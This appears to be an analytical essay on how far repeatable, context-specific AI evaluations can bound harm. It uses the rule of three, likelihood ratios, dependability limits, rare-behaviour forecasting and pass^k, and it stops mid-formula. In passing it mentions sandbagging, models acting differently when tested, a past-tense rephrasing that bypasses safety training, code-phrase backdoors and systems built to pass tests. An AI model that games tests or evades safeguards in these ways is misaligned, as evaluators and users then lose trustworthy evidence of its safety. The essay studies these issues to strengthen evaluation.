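# What repeatable, context-driven evaluations can and cannot show about harm from AI systems

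## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned procedure that puts the system through tasks or situations and scores what it does. Many evaluations compare systems on general skills such as mathematics or coding. Designers build a context-driven evaluation around one context of use, meaning the users, tasks, tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings that the system will have in service. Companies and governments base high-stakes release decisions partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People who rely on a good result usually take it to mean that the system does its job and does little harm.

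In the United States this work is called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, opened a draft method for comment in August 2026. An organisation that follows the draft works through four stages and ends with an assessment fitted to its own objectives. NIST's announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes TEVV as a source of evidence that systems can meet people's goals "while minimizing negative impacts". *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026), a short notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), makes a stronger claim, close to one of proof. It says that "context-driven, repeatable evidence" can verify that a system "reliably achieves its intended goals while minimizing potential harms".

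### The argument

At its strongest, the reasoning from good test results to low harm runs like this:

1. For a stated context of use, people can specify what the system should achieve and which harms it might do.
2. Evaluators can turn those goals and harms into scored tests.
3. The scores stay nearly the same when someone repeats the tests.
4. The test conditions represent the conditions of deployment.
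5. The system behaves in deployment as it behaves under test.
6. Therefore a system with good scores achieves its goals reliably in that context and keeps harm low there.

This is a respectable argument. It makes no claim about AI in general, and anyone who doubts its conclusion can check its premises. It does need enough test runs to distinguish a rare harm from an absent one. Premise 5, the linking assumption, connects behaviour under test to behaviour in use, and it could fail if a model recognises a test and acts differently because of it.

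The standard definitions tend to support this view. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework that the agency is now revising, validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. All three definitions tie the term to a context, which suggests that a test in that context could settle whether the term applies. NIST also recommends taking accuracy figures from realistic test sets that represent expected use, which is premise 4 stated as advice. Robustness fits less well, because under that heading NIST wants systems to minimise potential harm in unexpected settings too, and a test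 built around the expected setting leaves those out.

At a workshop in June 2024, Microsoft researcher Hanna Wallach described measurement and evaluation as the critical tools for verifying that a system meets its intended goals and avoids unwanted outcomes, according to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). Her fuller account, written with Desai and colleagues in *Position* (2025), is more guarded. It uses a four-stage process borrowed from the social sciences. The process starts with a loose background concept, such as "text that demeans social groups". People with a stake in the matter narrow this to an explicit definition by choosing particular groups and linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. Evaluators then build instruments, such as guidelines for human annotators who count each pattern in each output,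 and apply them to a sample of outputs to produce measurements. Every stage involves choices, and Wallach and colleagues argue that an instrument with good evidence of validity in one context may lack validity in another. They therefore support premise 2 as something evaluators can achieve with effort but should not assume.

Some harms are never tested for. At the same workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology described New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires audits for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. According to her account in the National Academies proceedings, advocates asked why the law left out disability and were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. A hiring tool could therefore pass the required audits and still discriminate against disabled applicants.

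MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, made an earlier proposal. In *AI Assurance*, Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) thought NIST's framework a useful start and wanted a repeatable engineering process to go with it. In their four-step process, the team discovers what needs assuring in the particular use, characterises and ranks the risks, evaluates them, and manages them. It repeats these steps until it reaches the level of assurance it wants. Requirements must be testable, and the harm and likelihood that make up each risk should be too. They considered it "not particularly useful, or even feasible" to assure AI in a general sense.

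The team tried the process on a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient, takes vital signs by camera and files them in the medical record. They identified 58 risks in the completed system. After testing the robot offline, in simulation, on the hardware and with human participants, they judged the risks adequately controlled, though with room for improvement. They also wrote plans for managing the robot over its working life but did not carry them out in the pilot. The judgement therefore rests on premises 4 and 5, and the pilot produced no record of the robot working on a ward to check those premises against.

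### Terms on which the argument turns

A test is repeatable if the same team gets nearly the same result each time it runs the test on the same system, and reproducible if a different team with its own set-up gets nearly the same result. A test can be repeatable without being reproducible, for instance when the score depends on a detail of the first team's prompts that the team never varies. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats replicable methods as generally desirable. It cautions that trade secrets may be an obstacle and that evaluations of automated vehicles and of test-scoring software will have to differ in some respects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

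Stable results are also only limited evidence that an instrument works well. Wallach and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a colleague notices that their list of demeaning patterns doesn't cover common slurs. An instrument based on that list could give the same count on every run while consistently missing the slurs.

A model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools, interface and the arrangements for people to oversee it. Wallach complained in the National Academies proceedings that evaluation tends to concentrate on models. This matters because a filter can catch a harmful output that the model alone would have delivered, and access to a payment tool can turn a silly sentence into a loss of money. Robbins and colleagues similarly argue that people may understand a general-purpose model's general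 risks well and still not know its risks in a particular mission. They recommend testing each component by itself, then the whole system, then the system with users and in its operational setting.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, or tendencies, which are how it tends to behave. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email may almost always refuse to, so its low rate of fraud in tests reflects its tendency. A different user or instruction might still get it to write the email, whereas rewording the request would not help if the model lacked the capability. Evidence that a model lacks a capability would therefore be more reassuring, but it is hard to get because a model may perform worse in a test than it does elsewhere. Researchers have seen this pattern, known as sandbagging, in experiments.

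Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose. A robot might pass verification by recording every pulse to within the specified error, yet fail validation because it keeps getting lost and is useless to the nurses. When the UMBC notice refers to using evidence to "verify" that a system achieves its intended goals, it is describing validation, which is harder. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) explains part of the difficulty. There is often a gap between what people want from AI and the concrete specification engineers use to build it. Developers of general-purpose models frequently avoid stating a definite purpose, which leaves little to validate against. NTIA draws a related distinction between checking a developer's claims about a system, which is easy when the claims are modest, and judging the system by criteria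 independent of those claims.

### Four claims about harm

The argument's conclusion is that the system "keeps harm low". People use that phrase, and the similar phrase "minimises harm", for at least four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

A null result, "no harm was seen", describes what happened in a test, and it is true if the record is honest. In red-teaming, a group of evaluators deliberately tries to make a system fail. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks this way does not imply that the risks are low. Faults often escape detection, particularly when the testers have limited access or resources.

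Concluding that harm is rare requires a harm rate, which is the share of uses, or of some other stated unit, in which a defined harmful event occurs. Because the conclusion is about deployment, how well the tests support it depends on how many cases the testers ran and whether those cases resemble real ones.

"Harm is lower than with the alternative" is a comparison, so nobody can establish it by studying one system alone. The alternative might be a human clerk, last year's software or no service at all. Some AI companies state their tolerance for risk in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk is worth measuring, but it can be low even when harm is common, if the alternatives cause as much harm. The baseline can also be a poor one. Habli's example is judging clinical AI against clinicians' past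 performance, which may be the wrong standard in new situations.

Taken literally, "minimises harm" means that harm is as low as it can be made. To support that claim, someone would have to compare the system with every feasible alternative, including versions with other safeguards and not deploying it at all. Testing one finished product cannot provide that comparison. I doubt that most people who write "minimise" mean anything so demanding.

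Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, reasoning that avoiding all harm is rarely feasible. This standard is more workable than requiring no harm at all, but it leaves open to whom the risk must be acceptable and what it should be compared with.

A system could reach a literal minimum of harmful answers by refusing every request, so the count of harms has to include those that come from refusing or failing to help. In the MITRE pilot, Robbins and colleagues singled out two hazards. The robot might mistake one patient for another, which could lead to the wrong treatment. It might also get lost, which they expected to happen often. Getting lost did harm mainly by delaying assessment and care, and a count of wrong actions alone would have missed those delays.

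Expected harm puts frequency and severity on one scale. For each kind of harm, multiply the harm rate by the severity and by the number of uses, then add up the results:

expected harm = Σ (harm rate × severity × number of uses), summed over the kinds of harm.

Two hypothetical chatbots each answer 100,000 questions about medicines in a year. In arbitrary units, a needless trip to the doctor has a severity of 1 and a hospital stay has a severity of 50.

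| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful events a year | 100 | 10 |
| Severity of each | 1 | 50 |
| Expected harm | 100 | 500 |

Chatbot B causes five times as much harm as chatbot A, even though its harm rate is a tenth of A's. Suppose the developer of chatbot A makes it refuse most questions about doses, and harmful answers fall from 100 to 40. If the refusals lead 100 people to skip medicine they need, at a severity of 2 each, they add 200 units of harm, and the total rises from 100 to 240. The number of people who go without depends on where else they can get advice, and it might be close to zero if they can phone a pharmacist.

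The calculation is no more reliable than its inputs. Severity weights are judgements, and Habli regards risk itself as partly a social construct, shaped by uncertainties that are difficult to quantify. Still, writing the weights down gives people specific judgements to dispute, which a harm rate alone does not.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how systems perform in tests before deployment and in the real world. They attribute it to three limitations, which are relevant to different premises of the argument.

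Many benchmarks, the standardised tests used to evaluate AI systems, do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. This is a problem for premise 2, the step from goals and harms to scored tests.

Benchmark performance also does not reliably predict behaviour in use, which counts against premises 4 and 5. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only in deployment. That may be too strong, because researchers found these errors by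 looking for them, and a better-aimed test might have found them too. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. NIST's open questions about AI measurement include what current evaluations measure and whether their results carry over to real-world settings.

Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. This is a problem for premise 1, because people can specify only the harms and circumstances they think of.

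None of these limitations concerns premise 3, since a perfectly repeatable benchmark can have all of them. Much of the evidence is about general benchmarks, however, and designing an evaluation for one context is a direct attempt to fix the problems with premises 2 and 4. It helps less with failures nobody has foreseen, although a narrow context with few users and tools has fewer possible failures to foresee.

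## What a run of passed tests proves about how often harm occurs

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 520 requests and finds no harmful answers. Suppose also that the tests capture the harm in question and resemble real use, and that the chatbot behaves the same way in service as it does under test. The evaluator could still miss the harm by chance, because a harm that occurs once in a thousand uses will quite often not occur in 520. The evaluator can calculate the remaining uncertainty using simple probability.

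### The rule of three

Call the harm rate p and the number of trials n, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, people rule out any harm rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

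(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 520 trials with no failures, solving the equation without the approximation gives p of about 0.57%, or one in 174.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons, who often read of operations with a complication rate of zero, and recommended the 3/n form for samples of more than 30 patients.

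The bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the test.

A low harm rate can still mean many harmful events. At a million uses a day, a rate of one in 10,000 produces 100 harmful events a day, and the 0.57% bound allows for up to about 5,700. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials with no harm, and to lower it to one event a day, about three million.

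Evaluators can also misuse the bound by adding up the upper bounds for several kinds of harm they have never observed to estimate expected harm. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine such figures. If ten harms are each tested in a separate set of 520 clean trials, the bounds add up to 5.7%, but if all ten rates were at their limits, the chance of ten clean runs would be about one in ten trillion. If the evaluator instead checked the same 520 outputs for all ten harms and found none, the bound on the share of outputs containing any of them would still be 0.57%.

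### How much a clean result should change a belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests. It is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and readers can check most of it with a calculator. Kaur assumes the harm rates because published estimates for leading models are sparse.

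The false-certification probability is the chance that a system with a given harm rate gets through the test without a single harmful output. For a harm rate of p and a test of n trials, it is (1 − p)^n. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. On a test of that size, a system that does harm once in 100 trials would have a 0.5% chance of a clean run, and one that does harm once in 1,000 trials would have a 59.4% chance.

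A second quantity, the likelihood ratio, measures how far the result should shift belief between two hypotheses. Let p₁ be an unacceptable harm rate and p₀ an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a null result is

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n.

The new odds that the system is unacceptable are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them. With 520 clean trials and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run gives a ratio of 0.073, and the probability falls to about 7%.

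The table gives Kaur's figures for four harm rates. In the last three rows, the acceptable rate is half the rate at the top of the column.

| | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no harm in 520 trials | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Chance of no harm in 2,100 trials | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| Clean trials needed to hold false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
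| Clean trials needed to halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Clean trials needed to cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials to test for. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, which is more than enough for a harm that occurs once in 100 trials but far too few for one that occurs once in 10,000.

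Which row matters depends on the stakes. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the system is unsafe, should ask for evidence that shifts those odds a hundredfold. If the regulator starts out more suspicious, the shift has to be larger. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most anyone could feasibly run, and passing all of them cannot halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. That limit is a judgement about cost, so a developer with cheaper trials could run more.

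People can disagree about the starting odds. Someone who begins at ten to one that the chatbot's rate is 1% rather than 0.5% will still give the 1% rate a probability of about 42% after 520 clean trials, while someone who begins at even odds will give it about 7%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using a deliberately neutral starting point to leave prior opinion out. Different "neutral" starting points can lead to conflicting advice when there are no events to count, and upper bounds chosen out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. The paper recommends stating what is already known and carrying the full uncertainty forward.

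Kaur also finds that when harm is common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. In a test of 520 trials, with the same two-to-one ratio between the hypotheses, this happens when the worse hypothesis is a rate above about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, however, both results favor the better hypothesis. If the worse hypothesis is a rate of 1%, for example, it predicts about five failures, so a single failure is fewer than expected and also supports the better hypothesis, though less strongly than a clean run does. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the worse rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. At 0.2%, according to the formulas, a clean run cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis by a factor of about 1.7, while a single failure raises them by a factor of about 1.2.

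It also applies only to questions about how often harm happens. Hundreds of refusals provide little evidence that a system can't produce a working recipe for a poison, and a single reproducible recipe is enough to show that it can.

### Comparing two systems

Showing that a new model does half as much harm as the old one takes many more trials than bounding the harm rate of one model, because the developer has to detect a difference between two counts that both vary by chance.

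Suppose the rates really are 1% and 0.5%. In 520 trials of each model, the old one would produce about five harmful outputs on average and the new one two or three. Counts this small vary by about two through chance alone, so the new model could easily look no better than the old one, or even worse. With 3,679 trials of each, the expected counts are about 37 and 18, and the new model will seldom look as bad as the old one by chance.

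That is Kaur's figure for 80% power, meaning the test would detect the improvement four times in five. It assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, needs 4,670 trials per model. For this comparison, AdvBench, with 520 items, has 22.6% power, and the 2,100-item suite has 59.3%. These percentages reflect sample size and do not rank the suites by quality, since the suites measure different things. One of them includes safe prompts to count needless refusals.

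A developer could therefore have good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1% but very little evidence that it is safer than its predecessor. A small test may also find no significant difference between two models even if one does twice as much harm as the other.

### When similar items count as fewer trials

All these calculations assume independent trials, but the trials in many test sets aren't independent. Test designers often write a few templates and produce variations on each. If a model refuses one request for help with a forged prescription, it will probably refuse the same request with a different drug name, so the second refusal adds little information.

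Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of similar items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 items provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur calls this method a rough guide and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly.

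Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes a related problem. According to Kaur, the documentation for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, reported four bad cases among 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Four in 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce bad cases. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures. Likewise, when an expert adapts each attack to the last reply, a hundred linked attempts make up one trial of the expert's method.

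### Failure rates too low to test for

Engineers faced the same difficulty with aircraft and nuclear reactors. Critical systems on civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this requirement reasonable but questioned whether anyone could show that software met it.

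They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no other information about it. Under a standard way of representing that ignorance, the probability that the program runs for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running 1,000 more without failing. It would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of doing so for a billion more.

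An observer with strong prior confidence can claim more, but the claim then comes almost entirely from that confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will succeed. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing beforehand about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a good record combined with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but they did not find the improvement dramatic.

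Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long testing would take. They considered a requirement of no more than one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission. For a system that just meets it, the expected wait for one failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve this, because testers find the frequent faults first and each further improvement takes longer than the last. For one program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six bugs that 23 would have to be removed to meet the requirement, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

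They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The exception was of little use for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. It is more relevant to language models, because a developer can run many copies at once without waiting for users to send requests.

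In a later newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The test harness (the software that runs the tests) and the test oracle (whatever decides whether each output is correct) then limit confidence in the results. If an automated grader misses half of all harmful answers, the upper bound from 520 clean trials doubles from 0.57% to about 1.15%. More trials would lower the bound but would not reveal that the grader is missing harmful answers. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. The lowest rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

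In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula as the rule of three to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. In the data they used, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If driverless cars had the same fatality rate as human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars cause injuries no more often than human drivers. Before release, the method is therefore practical for injuries but impractical for deaths, though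 records of cars already in service are a different kind of evidence.

### Why test results need a linking assumption

So far we have assumed that the trials are representative of real use. Without that assumption, no number of passed trials can put an upper bound on the rate of harm in deployment.

Kaur gives a counterexample. Suppose a system does harm on every input in some set and on no others. If those inputs are extremely rare in the distribution that testers draw from but make up nearly all of the inputs in deployment, the system will almost certainly pass the test and then do harm almost every time someone uses it. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice whenever a question is in Portuguese would pass an English test of any length, but it would give dangerous advice to most users in Lisbon. The test puts a sound bound on the harm rate only for questions in English.

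The same point applies to how the system works. A hypothetical chatbot could use a look-up table of safe answers for every test question and an unsafe model for everything else. It would pass however often the evaluators repeated the test. Conversely, a system that only looked up expert answers in a table would appear to have a dangerous capability that it lacks. Real language models don't consist of such tables, but dismissing the example on those grounds relies on a belief about how models generalise from one input to another, which test scores alone cannot justify.

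Some forms of the linking assumption are easier to defend than others. The simplest is that the tests are a random sample of real use. If evaluators fix the system first, then draw inputs at random from actual traffic, and nothing marks a trial as a test, the rule of three applies to that traffic however the system works internally. A look-up table prepared beforehand wouldn't help a system pass, because nobody could know which inputs to put in it. The bound covers only use that continues to resemble the sample.

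Evaluators can still bound the harm rate under a weaker assumption, but the bound is looser. Suppose they can defend the claim that no kind of input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, and that the system behaves the same way on a given input in both settings. The harm rate in deployment is then at most ten times the rate on test inputs, and 520 trials without harm bound it at 5.7%. No such factor exists in the Portuguese example, because the test contains no Portuguese. Researchers have to measure whether actual tests and actual use are similar enough to justify such an assumption.

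### Extrapolating from near misses

The arithmetic above treats each trial as a pass or a fail. Repeating a question can give more information, because a language model's answers usually involve some chance. If someone asks the same question 1,000 times, the model might refuse 997 times and comply three times. An ordinary test, which asks once, would very likely record a pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small chances of failure to predict failures that a small test would not contain.

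They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. This can mean sampling many answers to each query. If the target is one particular piece of text, the model's own output probabilities give the figure directly.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities and rises as p rises.
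3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. This plot is close to straight for one of them, the Gumbel.

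The forecast estimates how likely a model is to produce a harmful output in response to the worst query expected in a deployment of a given size. Jones and colleagues also use it to estimate the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every query once. That chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to elicit one. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting harm, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63%.

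For their main experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen among 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against queries they had held back. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give false reassurance.

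The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a logarithmic scale). Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been much less accurate. But many of the true probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error could be small in absolute terms. Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, where Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked whether they contained a key word from the instructions. The average error there was a factor of about 1.5, though a key word is still a crude sign that an answer would help someone make a poison.

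This partly gets around the sample sizes in the table, which apply to tests that only count failures. It also bears on Littlewood and Strigini's old objection that software lacks the continuity other engineers rely on. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will probably hold the expected load too, but a program can fail on one odd combination of inputs and work correctly on every input close to it. Elicitation probabilities restore some continuity, provided that dangerous queries resemble less dangerous ones that a small sample will pick up. If a model misbehaves only after a particular code phrase, there might be no such similar queries, and the ten highest scores would then not reveal the problem.

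The forecasts also depend on an assumption linking the tests to real use. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same distribution, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests. They expect the trend to hold for billions of queries, but checking it at that scale would be prohibitively expensive. They also propose updating the forecast with live traffic, which would make it less vulnerable to differences between test and use, but people would already be using the system by then.

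## Whether results hold when the same test is run again

The calculations so far start from the result of a single test. Premise 3 of the argument for trusting good results is that scores stay nearly the same when someone repeats the test. Evaluators have to work to achieve this with AI systems.

### Why scores change between runs

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Because of this randomness, a chatbot can refuse a request in one run and comply in the next, even when the request and settings are the same.

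At a temperature of zero the software always picks the most probable token, but some variation remains. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, but agents still often passed a task in one run and failed it in another.

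Temperature affects some systems more than others. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that several governments' AI institutes ran together. One agent's average score on Intercode, a set of 79 hacking puzzles, fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. A second agent was less sensitive to temperature, probably because its other settings already ruled out the least likely tokens.

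Rewording the instructions can also change the score. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions and found that some agents handled them much worse than others. The trouble with paraphrases is surprising because most agents handled simulated tool failures and renamed data fields well.

Changing an agent's tools may change how it works but hardly affect its score. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, both agents usually found another way to run them, and success rates fell only slightly. But on Intercode, one agent used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. With a tight limit on tokens, the same change might have lowered their scores a great deal.

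Between two runs of a test, a provider can update a model without changing its name, or alter the filters around it. A different score on the second run may then reflect a real change in the system, but evaluators who recorded only the model's name can't distinguish such a change from chance. Tests that involve browsing the web have a similar problem, because the pages change.

Graders can disagree about identical outputs. In the joint exercise, two language models and human annotators judged whether agents had behaved safely. Depending on the language of the task, one model disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. For example, the models classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans recorded a failure, but the models sometimes recorded a pass. The models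 were more lenient than the humans in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. The humans sometimes disagreed with each other too, so their labels are an imperfect standard.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, says that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variance.

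### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because a single run can mislead, evaluators often repeat each task and combine the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c out of n attempts at a task, evaluators can estimate both:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The evaluators then average over the tasks. When k is close to n, the estimate for a single task is rough. For example, nine successes in ten attempts give a pass^8 of 20%.

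Pass@k better measures what a determined attacker could do, since the attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Pass^k is more useful for evaluating a service that has to work every time, such as one that issues refunds.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard for it, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The table compares this agent with two others that have the same average success rate on 100 tasks but fail in different patterns.

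| Agent | Average success | Pass^8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 80 tasks, half the time on 20 | 90% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Always succeeds on 90 tasks, never on 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If repeated attempts at the same task are independent, an average success rate of 90% implies a pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed) of at least 43%. It is exactly 43% when every task has the same success rate, and higher when success rates differ between tasks.

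A higher pass^8 isn't always better for users. The agent in the bottom row is perfectly repeatable, so it fails the same ten tasks every time. If those tasks are refunds to customers who paid by gift card, the agent will never refund them, however often they ask. The agent in the top row occasionally fails every customer, but a second request will usually work.

Pass^8 also describes eight attempts at one task. If any of the three agents attempts eight different tasks, chosen at random from the hundred, it has a little over a 40% chance of succeeding at all eight.

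### How consistent agents are

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, along with a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while using tools to look up and change records. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. Even agents built on leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 was below 25% in the retail part. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training more reliable agents, applies pass^k to the same benchmark.

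Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each task five times on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the other was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They scored the consistency of each task as

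(2p − 1)²,

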